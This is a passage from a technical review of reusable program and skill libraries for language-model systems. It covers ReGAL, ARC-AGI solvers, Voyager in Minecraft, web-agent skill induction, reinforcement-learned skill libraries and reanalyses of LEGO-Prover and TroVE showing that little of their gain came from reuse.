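| LOGO drawing | 45.6% | 57.1% | 36.9% | 49.3% |
| Questions about dates | 42.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| Crafting items in a text game | 18.8% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| Algebra problems | 14.0% | 17.6% | 43.2% | 55.4% |
| Questions about tables | 29.1% | 27.9% | 87.4% | 89.2% |

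Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested five models on these five sets of tasks. Helpers raised the average score in 21 of the 25 combinations and lowered it in three. GPT-3.5 gained about 12 points in drawing and algebra but less than two on dates and tables, where it already scored close to 90%. Those tasks left less room for improvement, but the helpers also removed a smaller share of the errors, about 13% compared with 20% in drawing and algebra.

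This is better evidence for stored functions than LILO's results, because both versions had worked examples from the same programs. But the model rarely used the helpers unless it was first prompted to think about which ones might be relevant, and this extra reasoning may account for part of the gain.

ReGAL's ablations used CodeLlama-13B on separate development tasks. Presenting the groups of programs in random order lowered the score on drawing tasks from 55% to 36%, so ReGAL depends on a good order of tasks, as OOPS did. Leaving out the second tries lowered the score on date tasks from 77% to 52%.

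ReGAL's helpers also raised the score on 76 text-game tasks with items that were not in the training programs, from 7.8% to 11.4%. Removing helpers that failed on 20 further practice tasks raised it to 14.9%, and learning new helpers from those tasks raised it to 17.2%. Each difference amounts to only a few tasks.

### Libraries for the ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test whether a system can work out new rules. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles share basic ideas such as symmetry, counting and gravity, so a library of reusable programs should be useful.

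*Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* reports that DreamCoder solved 4.5% of ARC's public evaluation puzzles using PeARL, a hand-built language of grid operations. Ryan Greenblatt did much better in 2024 without a library. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle and chose among them by checking which reproduced the examples. Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% later that year by having a model improve its best programs over several rounds. Neither system carried anything over from one puzzle to the next.

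Eric Pang added such a memory in 2025. His system, published with a write-up as *arc_agi*, stores whole programs. It built its library by going through 1,000 training puzzles and keeping 538 programs. For each new puzzle, it runs every stored program on the examples, favours those that come closest, and gives two of them to the model Grok-4 along with their errors. Grok-4 then writes new programs, and the system adds the best one to the library. The system does not extract shared parts as DreamCoder does, and its reuse is mostly soft, though ARC Prize, which runs the competition, calls the collection a library of abstractions.

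Berman's second system, described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, also uses Grok-4 but has no library. The model writes instructions in English, tests them on the examples and improves them, starting from scratch for each puzzle. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of puzzles from 2025.

| System | Carried over between puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
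| Grok-4 alone | nothing | 66.7% | 16.0% | $1.01 |
| Pang's system | whole programs | 77.1% | 26.0% | $2.56 |
| Berman's second system | nothing | 79.6% | 29.4% | $8.42 |

The costs in the first two rows come from a table reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). Pang's system beat Grok-4 alone by about ten points on both sets, but the write-up reports no run of the system without its library. The system also made ten attempts per puzzle and showed the model its errors, and both could raise the score without stored programs. In the second of the two rounds, the best stored program for a puzzle may also be one that the system wrote for that same puzzle in the first round.

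Berman's system reached similar scores with the same model and no library. It cost over three times as much, but the lack of a library may not be the reason, because testing English instructions requires further calls to the model, while running a Python program costs almost nothing.

*ArcMemo* (2025) stores general concepts instead of programs and keeps updating them as it solves puzzles. It outscored comparable methods. It was crucial to include only a relevant subset of the concepts in each prompt, because the growing memory would otherwise become too much for the model to handle.

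A system can also use its experience to train the model itself. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) presents SOAR, which trains a language model on its own search attempts. A program that fails on one puzzle still correctly solves the puzzle its outputs define, so even failed attempts can become training examples. DreamCoder's dreams produce training examples in a similar way.

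*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the main theme of work in 2025 as repeatedly improving a program for a single puzzle. Scores have since risen far above those of 2025. In 2026 the start-up Confluence Labs reported that it used language models to write programs that scored 97.9% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $11.77 per puzzle.

### Shared libraries from whole code bases

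Most of these systems learn from short programs. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can build libraries for ordinary software. Their method, Librarian, groups similar Python programs and asks a model for eight ways to rewrite each group with shared functions. It discards versions that pass fewer tests than the originals and keeps the remaining version with the shortest description length.

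Librarian measures this length using the probabilities a language model assigns to the code, so predictable code counts as short even if it has many symbols.

On ten collections of 30 solutions to programming contests, Librarian reduced the total description length, including the library, by 47%. The share of tests passed rose by 6 percentage points to 91%. Each library had about ten functions, each called five times on average. But 38% of the functions were used only once, so they weren't directly reused.

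Agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini did worse when they had to plan and carry out the whole job. On the contest programs, one shortened the code by 17% but passed only 74% of the tests, and the other made the code longer. On larger projects, the agents increased the description length in all 12 reported collections, by factors of 1.2 to 9.1. Sometimes an agent wrote and imported a shared library, then wrote the same functions again instead of calling them. Both models date from early 2025, and Kovačič and colleagues expected later ones to follow long instructions much better.

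Kovačič and colleagues warn that compression may not lead to reuse, so they also tested their selection method on new tasks. They kept ReGAL's set-up but generated five versions of each rewrite and chose the one with the shortest description length. GPT-3.5's score rose from 49% to 70% in drawing and from 90% to 95% on dates. ReGAL's original helpers had added only 12 points in drawing, so the choice of functions can matter more than whether there is a library at all.

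### What a library adds to a model that knows the functions

Description length helps explain why stored functions benefit some models and tasks more than others. Suppose a fragment has 20 tokens and a language model gives each correct token a probability of 95%. Writing out the fragment takes about 1.5 bits, while choosing a stored function from ten equally likely ones takes about 3.3, so using the function makes the program harder to write. If the model gives each token a probability of 50%, the fragment takes 20 bits and the function saves almost 17.

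A library can therefore still help a strong model with code it can't predict, such as the rules of an unfamiliar game or the conventions of a particular project. As models improve, they can predict more code, so this reason for storing functions applies to fewer of them.

Recent models can also pick up an unfamiliar language from a few examples. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write programs for ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a specialised language. The researchers showed the model five puzzles with human-written solutions and sampled five programs for each new puzzle. It produced correct programs for 361 of 392 evaluation puzzles. The language was a library made by people, and the examples allowed soft reuse, but the system did not learn any new functions. The programs were for a study of people's mistakes, so the researchers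 did not test how many Gemini could write without the examples.

A library can also make a smaller model good enough for a job. With ReGAL's helpers, CodeLlama-13B solved 57% of the drawing tasks, while GPT-3.5 solved 49% with the same helpers and 37% without them. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that the library is built only once, while a larger model costs more to run on every task.

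## Skills stored as code: Voyager in Minecraft and agents on the web

Stitch, LILO and ReGAL build their libraries from short programs that each solve a separate task, but an agent in a game or a web browser has to carry out many actions in a row and react to the result of each. Since 2023, researchers have let such agents turn successful series of actions into skills, which are reusable procedures kept outside the language model. Voyager, an early and influential example, stores its skills as code. Its library contributed much less to its speed than the headline figures suggest, though it seems to have helped more with harder tasks. On the web, agents have gained about 4 to 20 percentage points from skills that they or a stronger model wrote. The newest systems also train the model to choose, use and write skills.

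### How Voyager works

Minecraft is a video game with no fixed goal, in which players gather materials and make tools. Wooden tools let them mine stone, stone tools let them mine iron, and iron tools let them mine diamonds. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, had GPT-4 explore this world by writing programs. They never retrained the model, so Voyager keeps what it learns in its stored programs and its lists of completed and failed tasks. It repeats these steps:

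1. **Choosing a task.** GPT-4 receives the player's inventory, health and surroundings, along with the lists of earlier tasks. It proposes a new task that should lead to new discoveries without being too hard yet.
2. **Finding skills.** GPT-3.5 writes a short suggestion for solving the task, and Voyager uses it to retrieve five programs from the library.
3. **Writing code.** GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program, which can call the retrieved programs and basic functions such as mining a block or crafting an item.
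4. **Running it.** Voyager runs the program and collects error messages and feedback from the game, for example that it needs two more planks to make sticks.
5. **Checking the result.** A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it isn't, this instance suggests a correction and the first one revises the program. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.
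6. **Storing the program.** If the check succeeds, the program enters the library as a new skill.

Voyager finds its skills by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. GPT-3.5 describes each new program, and Voyager stores the program under the embedding of this description. For a new task, Voyager computes the embedding of the suggestion from step 2 together with the latest feedback from the game, and retrieves the five programs with the closest embeddings. It can therefore retrieve a program for fighting zombies when the task is to fight a spider.

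The prompt contains five skills however large the library grows, whereas every function that DreamCoder adds gives it more programs to search. But if the right program isn't among the five, GPT-4 has to write it again.

GPT-4 can call a retrieved program (direct reuse) or use it as an example for writing a new one (soft reuse). The prompt encourages direct reuse with a statement that later functions will build on the one GPT-4 is writing.

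### How much of the speed came from the library

In its best-known result, Voyager made its first wooden tool 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, an agent program that splits a goal into smaller ones. The table shows the average number of prompting rounds each system needed to reach each level of tools, over three runs.

| Level | AutoGPT | Voyager without its library | Full Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
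| Wooden tools | 92 ± 72 | 7 ± 2 | 6 ± 2 |
| Stone tools | 94 ± 72 | 9 ± 4 | 11 ± 2 |
| Iron tools | 135 ± 103 | 29 ± 11 | 21 ± 7 |
| Diamond tools | not reached | not reached | 102, in one run of three |

Without its library, Voyager was still 13 times faster than AutoGPT at the wooden level. AutoGPT also lacked Voyager's way of choosing tasks and its check for success. When Wang and colleagues had Voyager attempt tasks in a random order, it discovered 93% fewer kinds of items. Without the check for success, it discovered 73% fewer.

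The library made no clear difference for wooden or stone tools. It saved eight rounds on average for iron tools. If the ranges in the table are standard deviations, the standard error of this difference is about 7.5 rounds, so the saving could easily be due to chance. Only the full system reached diamond tools, but one success in three runs against none in three is also weak evidence.

Stored programs should matter more as tasks get harder, because there is more earlier work to build on. The results fit this expectation, but they come from very few runs. Moving from stone to iron tools took 10 rounds with the library and 20 without it. Over 160 rounds, the full system discovered 63 kinds of items, while the version without a library tended to stop making progress in the later stages.

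A rerun of Voyager suggests how much choices other than the skill library matter. In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o and changed the prompts only as needed to make the system work. Voyager then needed 11 rounds for a wooden pickaxe, 19 for a stone one and 25 for an iron one, which it made in two of three runs. Changing the model therefore added eight rounds at the stone level, as many as the library had saved at the iron level. Smyth and Suglia suspect that the original prompts suited GPT-4 better.

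### Using the library in a new world

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues put Voyager in a new Minecraft world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not seen. It kept its library and had at most 50 rounds per task.

| Task | Rounds without the library | Rounds with the library | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 36 (two runs of three) | 19 ± 3 | 1.9 times |
| Golden sword | 30 ± 9 | 18 ± 7 | 1.7 times |
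| Lava bucket | 27 ± 9 | 21 ± 5 | 1.3 times |
| Compass | 26 ± 3 | 18 ± 2 | 1.4 times |

This is better evidence for Voyager's library than the first experiment, because the library helped on all four tasks. It also helped AutoGPT, which failed all 12 attempts without it but succeeded in four of 12 with it.

The library saves an average of about 11 rounds per task. If building it took a full run of 160 rounds, Voyager would have to solve about 15 such tasks to save as many rounds as the library took to build. This calculation applies only if the purpose of the run was to build the library, because the exploration also had other results, such as the items Voyager discovered.

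A finished library can help a weak model much more. *ODYSSEY* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 40 basic Minecraft skills and 183 skills built from them. The agents also retrieved skills by embedding, but they did not have to discover them. Many of these programs first meet their own prerequisites. The one for mining a diamond, for example, checks whether the player has an iron pickaxe and, if not, runs the program for making one. With this library, the system obtained a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of 120 runs. In a separate test of free exploration without the library, a model with eight billion parameters could barely write working code.

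An agent that writes its own skills also has to recognize which ones work. Voyager's check sometimes missed a success, as when it didn't treat spider string as a sign that the player had defeated a spider. In building tasks with Smyth and Suglia's version, the check reported 20 successes in 50 attempts, and two of those reports were wrong. A false report of success can put a faulty program in the library, where later programs may call it.

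### Three ways to learn skills on the web

Websites are well suited to reusing skills because many tasks involve the same steps, such as searching for a product or opening an account page. Researchers often test web agents on WebArena, which has 812 tasks on simulated websites. The sites include an online shop and its administration pages, a forum, a site for software projects and a map. A program checks whether the agent has completed each task.

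*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores skills as written routines called workflows. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent Skill Induction, which tests skills before storing them as Python functions. Both systems learn while they work through the tasks. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the agent practise on each website in advance.

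| System | Model | WebArena tasks solved without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | GPT-4 | 15.0% | 35.5% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Agent Skill Induction | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.7% | 40.4% |
| SkillWeaver | GPT-4o | 22.6% | 29.8% |
| SkillWeaver, skills from GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 14.1% |

### Workflows taken from successful runs

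After each task, Agent Workflow Memory has a language model judge whether the agent succeeded. If it did, a model extracts reusable routines, called workflows, and replaces specific details with placeholders, such as "product name" for "dry cat food". Each step of a workflow describes the page, explains the reasoning and gives the action. Agent Workflow Memory then adds the workflows for that website to the agent's prompt.

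With GPT-4, workflows raised the success rate from 15.0% to 35.5% and reduced the average number of steps from 7.9 to 5.9. The agent without workflows scored 23.5% in an earlier test that also gave it each page's HTML, but 15.0% is the fairer baseline because both agents received pages in the same format.

Part of this gain probably comes from nearly identical tasks. WebArena creates many of its tasks from templates by changing a name or a number, so a workflow from one task can almost solve the next. On 197 tasks that each came from a different template, workflows raised the score from 20.5% to 33.2%. The gain was 13 points instead of 20, though the agent also had fewer tasks to learn from.

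Workflows can build on each other. After learning to find a place by its name, the agent used those steps in a longer workflow for finding the place's postal code. On the map site, the success rate rose quickly over the first 40 or so tasks and then levelled off.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version that keeps whole successful runs, after removing duplicates and actions that didn't work. It solved 35.6% of the tasks, almost the same as the version that extracts shorter routines. DreamCoder, by contrast, did better than systems that stored only complete solutions. A language model can pick out the relevant part of a long example, so it depends less on having that part extracted beforehand.

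To test transfer between websites, Wang and colleagues used Mind2Web, a benchmark that scores each step of a recorded task. In areas new to the agent, workflows from other areas raised the share of correct steps from 18.6% to 32.6%, and workflows it learned in the new area raised it to 35.5%. The agent still completed fewer than 2% of these tasks without an error, with or without workflows.

The benefit also depends on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, workflows added less than 4 points on WebArena, and the average number of steps rose from 5.6 to 5.9. This fits the idea that a library adds less to a model that can already do the tasks, although the two comparisons differ in other details.

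### Testing skills before storing them

Agent Skill Induction also starts with runs that a language model has judged successful. The model turns parts of such a run into Python functions and rewrites the run to call them. In one example, the agent has to count the product reviews that mention "satisfied". One new function opens the page with all reviews, and another searches them for a given term.

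The system then repeats the task with the new functions. It replays the recorded run only up to the last call to a new function, and the agent has to finish the task itself. A full replay would end with the correct answer even if the functions had failed, because the answer is part of the recording. The system stores the functions the agent used only if the model again judges the task complete, the run includes at least one new function, and every function call changes the page.

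Only 15.6% of the attempts to create skills passed this test, while Agent Workflow Memory added new workflows in 31.4% of cases. The stricter selection seems to be worthwhile. On the shopping site, Wang and colleagues compared several ways of storing skills:

| How the agent received its skills | Tasks solved on the shopping site |
|---|---|
| No skills | 32.6% |
| Untested, as text in the prompt | 32.6% |
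| Tested, as code in the prompt | 36.4% |
| Tested, as text in the prompt | 39.0% |
| Tested, as functions it can call | 40.1% |

Untested skills didn't help in this comparison. Tested skills written as text added 6.4 points, and making them callable added another 1.1. Code in the prompt did worse than text because the agent often tried to call functions it could only read. Storing skills as code therefore helped mainly because the skills could be tested.

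*Lifting Traces to Logic* (2026) describes two common ways to verify such skills. Some systems ask a language model to judge them, and others restore the earlier state of the environment and run them there. Agent Skill Induction combines the two by running the skill and having a model judge the outcome. Running a skill again to verify it takes extra computation, and the number of steps in the final solutions doesn't include it.

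Callable skills save more steps on longer tasks. On WebArena, they reduced the average number of steps from 5.6 to 5.0. In a set of longer tasks that required changing both a billing and a shipping address, the agent finished in four steps with callable skills and 27 with written workflows, but reached the limit of 50 steps without either.

A function can also be too rigid. When someone types "New York" into a flight-booking site, the site may show a list of airports to choose from. A function that carries out a fixed series of actions doesn't let the agent look at this list before continuing. In an experiment with callable workflows, Wang, Mao and colleagues found that the agent used them in only 18.5% of tasks.

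Skills from simulated websites were partly useful on real ones. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues tested ten tasks each on Target, Reddit and Google Maps. With the functions it had learned on simulated sites, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 90% on Target, from 40% to 77% on Reddit and from 63% to 93% on Google Maps. The function for product searches also worked on Target. The one for sorting products did not, because it selected an option from a drop-down menu and Target uses a sidebar instead. The agent usually recognized and avoided such functions. Letting it update its skills on the new sites left the success rates unchanged but saved a few more steps.

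### Practising before the tasks arrive

SkillWeaver can learn without tasks from users. GPT-4o looks at a website and proposes a skill to practise, such as identifying a pill by its colour and the letters printed on it. The agent tries it, and a language model judges whether it succeeded. If it did, the system writes a Python function for the skill, then tests and corrects the function, making up suitable inputs where necessary. PowerPlay also invents its own tasks, but unlike PowerPlay, SkillWeaver does not check that a new skill leaves the old ones intact.

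Zheng and colleagues let the agent practise for 160 rounds on each website, where a round is an attempt at a new skill or a test of an existing one. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 22.6% to 29.8% on WebArena, and from 40.2% to 56.2% on 57 tasks on four live websites. It did not improve on one of the live sites, which sells cars. The functions often brought the agent to the right page there, but it failed at the last steps.

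The agent that learned skills practiced for 800 rounds across the five simulated websites, about one round for each test task. The agent without skills got no comparable computation, so the experiment doesn't show whether that agent could have solved as many tasks by using the same amount for extra attempts.

Skills also helped a weaker model that had not written them. GPT-4o-mini solved 14.1% of the tasks with GPT-4o's functions and 9.2% without them. This was a larger relative gain than GPT-4o's but a smaller absolute one, and GPT-4o-mini's success rate remained well below that of GPT-4o without skills. Both models sometimes failed to choose the right function or called it with the wrong input. In one recipe search, the agent entered "chocolate chip, -nuts" and found nothing.

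After enough practice, SkillWeaver began to write functions that call several earlier ones. For example, a function for filtering search results first calls another to close a pop-up, then two more to narrow the results. Zheng and colleagues describe this as skills building on each other, but they don't measure how much these combined functions contribute to the success rate.

### Training the model to use its library

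In all the systems described so far, the language model stays the same and only the library changes. Several systems from 2026 also train the model by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to success more likely. Because this training lets the model learn from experience even without a library, a fair test of the library's benefit compares the system with a model that had the same training but no library.

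Two common test environments are ALFWorld, a text-based household in which an agent might have to heat an object and put it on a table, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. *SkillRL* (2026), an early system of this kind, has a stronger "teacher" model write skills from successful and failed attempts. Two later systems, Skill1 and SkillGraph, extend this idea in different ways.

In *Skill1*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a single model to write a search query, rank the skills that an embedding search returns, attempt the task with the top-ranked skill, and write a new skill. A skill consists of a strategy and a description of when to use it, both in plain language. The system stores the new skill only if the attempt succeeded.

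Each part of the process gets its own reward, all based on whether the attempt succeeded (r = 1) or failed (r = 0). For every skill s, the system keeps a running average U(s) of the results of attempts in which the search returned it:

U(s) ← (1 − α) · U(s) + α · r

Here α sets how quickly the average changes. The model earns a higher reward for ranking when its order agrees with these averages. For writing a new skill, the reward is

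r − max U(s),

where the maximum runs over the skills that the search returned. If the best of them has an average of 0.9, a success earns only 0.1. If the best has an average of 0.3, the same success earns 0.7. The model therefore gains most from writing skills for situations that the library does not yet cover well.

Every skill in the search results shares the credit for a success, even if the agent didn't use it. PRODIGY had the same weakness. Shi and colleagues defend this by arguing that skills returned by the same search are relevant to the same kind of task.

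*SKILLGRAPH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) links skills to show which must come before others, which general skills support more specific ones, and which often occur together in successful attempts. For a new task, the system starts with the general skills and those for the same type of task, then follows the links to find others. It gives the model up to eight skills, in the order the model should apply them.

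The teacher model, OpenAI's o3, writes and revises the skills. It adds skills after failures, combines those with similar links, and splits those that are too broad. The system drops a skill if it succeeds less than 15% of the time after at least 20 uses. It also holds back advanced skills until the simpler ones succeed often enough. During training on WebShop, the collection grew from about 20 skills to about 140, but the number in active use levelled off earlier.

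All the results below use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, and GiGPO is a refined version of it.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no library | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, no library | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| SkillRL | 89.9% | 72.7% |
| Skill1 | 97.5% | 82.9% |
| Skill1 without its library | 80.9% | – |
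| SkillGraph | 93.1% | 84.4% |
| SkillGraph without its initial fine-tuning | 73.4% | 67.2% |

The cleanest comparison is between Skill1 with and without its library, since both versions had the same training budget. The library added 16.6 points on ALFWorld and helped most on tasks with several stages. Success at heating an object rose from 71% to 99%, while simple tasks of picking up an object and putting it somewhere were already at 97% without the library.

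Most of this gain remained when the library stored raw records of successful attempts instead of skills written by the model. The success rate was still 92.4%. Turning these records into short strategies added the last 5 points and slowed the library's growth.

The choice of training method can matter almost as much as the library. GiGPO, the best method without a library, reached 90.8%, only 6.7 points below Skill1. Each training step of Skill1 also took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as a step of plain GRPO, so Skill1 used more computing time if both were trained for the same number of steps. By step 100, its library had reached its limit of 5,000 skills.

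SkillGraph's lead over plain GRPO is harder to attribute to its library. It scored 15.5 points higher on ALFWorld and 18.3 points higher on WebShop, but it was also fine-tuned on o3's examples before reinforcement learning. Without this fine-tuning, it did worse than plain GRPO on ALFWorld and only one point better on WebShop. Li and colleagues don't report a version with the fine-tuning but no skills, which would show how much the skills contribute.

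### Learning when to leave a skill alone

A skill can fit a task and still be unnecessary. In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of runs on several benchmarks, one with access to skills and one without. Skills improved the outcome in about 14% of the pairs, worsened it in 8% and made no clear difference in 78%. Harmful uses often closely resembled helpful ones, so embedding search may not distinguish them.

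Chen and colleagues therefore trained models to decide at each point whether to use a skill. Their method, SelSkill, continues an unfinished run twice, once with a skill and once without. The model learns to prefer the continuation that succeeds or, if both succeed, the shorter one. The library stays fixed throughout.

On ALFWorld, giving an eight-billion-parameter model access to skills initially lowered its success rate by about 3 points. After training with SelSkill, its success rate was 7.8 points higher than without skills, although some of this gain may come from the additional training. The model also made fewer skill calls, averaging 0.44 per task instead of 2.55, and needed about 17 steps per task instead of 24.

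## LEGO-Prover and TroVE: gains that did not come from reuse

Mathematics seems well suited to stored solutions, since mathematicians use old theorems to prove new ones. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas and TroVE stores Python functions, and their developers reported higher scores than comparable systems without a library. Later tests showed that neither system used more than a handful of stored items in a second solution, and that the library made little or no difference when systems with and without it had the same amount of computation. Most newer theorem provers that keep a pool of lemmas start a new pool for each problem, but two systems from 2026 carry lemmas or proofs over to new problems and solve more of them as a result.

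### How LEGO-Prover works

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that turns ordinary mathematical proofs into formal ones that the program Isabelle can check. Its test problems come from miniF2F, a set of 488 problems at high-school competition level, half for validation and half for testing. For each problem, the system receives a formal statement and an English proof written by a person or GPT-4.

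Two groups of processes run side by side, both using versions of GPT-3.5. The first, called the prover, works on the problems:

1. It breaks the English proof into smaller steps and lists lemmas that might help.
2. It retrieves four to six lemmas from the library by embedding.
3. It writes a complete Isabelle file, in which it can copy the retrieved lemmas, adapt them or write new ones.
4. Isabelle checks the file. Correct lemmas enter the library, and the statements of failed ones join a list of requests.

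The second group, called the evolver, tries to prove the requested lemmas. It also rewrites stored lemmas to make them more general, for example by replacing particular numbers with variables. The library grew to 22,532 lemmas, of which the prover had written only 11%.

With up to 100 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 57.0% of the validation problems and 50.0% of the test problems, compared with 48.0% and 45.5% for the best earlier system. The 57.0% figure includes every problem solved in either of two runs, one using English proofs written by people and the other using English proofs written by GPT-4. The better run solved 55.3% on its own.

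In an ablation with 50 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 50.4% of the validation problems with its library and 47.1% without it, a difference of about eight problems. The gap widened as the library grew. But the version without a library also had no evolver, so it didn't retry failed lemmas and used much less computation.

LEGO-Prover's developers also inspected 135 solved problems by hand. Retrieved lemmas had helped with 24% of them, and in about half of those, the proof contained the lemma itself. This shows that the prover used its lemmas, but not that any lemma helped with more than one problem.

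### How TroVE works

In *TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024), a language model answers questions about mathematics, tables and images by writing Python programs. The main model tested was CodeLlama-7B, a small open model. The mathematics questions are 3,201 competition problems in seven subjects from the MATH dataset. TroVE builds a separate library for each subject as it answers the questions, without access to the correct answers.

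For each question, the model writes 15 programs: five that should use functions from the library, five that should define a new function, and five that use neither. TroVE runs them all, discards those that crash and chooses the most common answer. If two answers are equally common, it picks the program with the fewest operations. If the winning program defines a new function, TroVE adds it to the library. Periodically, TroVE removes functions that it has used fewer than ½ · log₁₀(n) times after n questions, a threshold of 1.5 uses after 1,000 questions.

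Wang and colleagues report success rates 30% to 120% higher than when the same model writes programs directly. In number theory, for example, the rate rose from 16% to 25%. They reported the best of five runs for each method.

TroVE also reports that shuffling the questions made almost no difference. The paper presents this as a strength, but it also fits a system that builds little on its earlier work. ReGAL did depend on a good order, though the comparison is loose because TroVE's original order did not run from easy to hard either.

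### Counting the reuse

In 2024, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined LEGO-Prover's published records, which contain the final, successful attempt for each solved problem. The library held over 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233, about 6%, appeared in the prompts for these attempts. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. Searching for lemmas by name, which also finds slightly modified copies, raised the count to six. None appeared in three solutions.

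These figures come from a rerun of TroVE, because the original records were not public. The final libraries for all seven subjects held 15 functions in total, not counting lines that import existing Python packages. Four subjects had none. Across 3,201 questions, TroVE reused a function in a correct solution only three times: a test for prime numbers twice and a test for perfect squares once.

They then removed sharing between problems and changed as little else as possible. In LEGO-Prover, each problem got its own library and its own evolver, so the system could still retry failed lemmas but could not pass lemmas from one problem to another. On 12 problems, this version solved one fewer than the original. The original's extra solutions may have drawn on stored lemmas, but only on very simple ones, such as the fact that a² is never negative.

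Researchers tested TroVE without its library by replacing the five programs meant to use it with more of the other two kinds, keeping the total at 15. On number theory, the success rate rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. The version without a library did better in three of the four subjects tested and slightly worse in geometry, where the library contained only import lines.

### Why soft use did not amount to soft reuse

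LEGO-Prover's developers had argued that many of their lemmas helped as models for the prover to edit. In 2025, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested this claim with the measure described earlier, which counts how many of a lemma's words would have to change for it to appear in a solution. If d of its N words have to change, counting symbols as words, the similarity is

1 − d/N.

For example, the lemma "for all x , x * x ≥ 0" has nine words. If the closest match in a solution is "for all y , y * y ≥ 0", three words have to change, so the similarity is 67%. The two statements mean the same thing, so the measure can understate use when the prover renames variables. It can also overstate use, because extra words in the solution don't lower the similarity, and a long proof may contain most of a short lemma's words by chance.

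A similarity score therefore means little without a comparison. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared the lemmas in the prover's prompts with lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not retrieved, and with unrelated lemmas written by people. The retrieved lemmas were more likely than the others to closely match at least one solution. The same model had written the retrieved and unretrieved lemmas for the same problems, so the difference suggests that the prover drew on its prompt.

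When they counted only lemmas that matched at least two solutions, the difference between retrieved and unretrieved lemmas disappeared. The prover used its lemmas, but it usually used each one for only one problem. Retrieval was partly responsible, because some solved problems shared no retrieved lemma with any other solved problem.

Direct counts also showed little reuse. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, three runs on the full test set produced 189 solutions. Thirteen of them contained a retrieved lemma word for word, but no lemma appeared word for word in more than one solution.

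### LEGO-Prover at equal cost

If the lemmas were not reused, something else must have raised LEGO-Prover's score. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared it with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system that asks a language model to turn the English proof directly into an Isabelle proof. Earlier comparisons gave both systems the same number of attempts, but a LEGO-Prover attempt takes more computation because its prover calls the model twice and its evolver runs alongside. The model calls for one LEGO-Prover attempt cost 5.8 times as much as those for one Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt with GPT-4o-mini, 5.9 times as much with GPT-4o and 14.2 times as much with o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers.

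| Model and share of test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover led by 4 to 8 points given the same number of attempts. But at the same cost, it led by less than a point in one test and trailed in the others.

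Matching costs in this way leaves LEGO-Prover only 4 to 17 attempts per problem, perhaps too few to build a useful library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore also ran LEGO-Prover to completion and gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts instead. Draft-Sketch-Prove still did much better with GPT-4o-mini and about as well with GPT-4o. They could not afford a comparably long run with o3-mini, so the library might still help with a reasoning model.

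### TroVE with the same number of samples

Sesterhenn and colleagues applied the same test to TroVE. Its lead almost disappeared when the plain model could also write 15 programs per question. With one program per question, the plain model scored 14%, close to its published 12%, so the published comparison probably allowed TroVE 15 programs per question and the plain model only one.

They also found that TroVE's code did not implement the vote as described. It first chose a winner among the five programs of each kind, then voted among the three winners. Suppose that in each kind, two programs give the correct answer and three give the same wrong answer, but the wrong answer is different for each kind. The correct answer has six of the 15 votes and each wrong answer has three, yet the correct answer loses within every kind. Using a single vote among all 15 programs raised TroVE's success rate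 from 22% to 25%.

| Programs per question | Plain model | TroVE, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 19% |
| 6 | 21% | 22% |
| 9 | 23% | 24% |
| 12 | 23% | 25% |
| 15 | 24% | 25% |

The remaining lead of about one point is not statistically significant, and it may not come from the library. TroVE's three kinds of prompt produce more varied answers, with 5.5 different answers per question compared with 4.8 for the plain model. The programs meant to use the library contributed least to this variety. They were the only ones to find the correct answer for 4% of the questions, compared with 8% for programs that define a new function.

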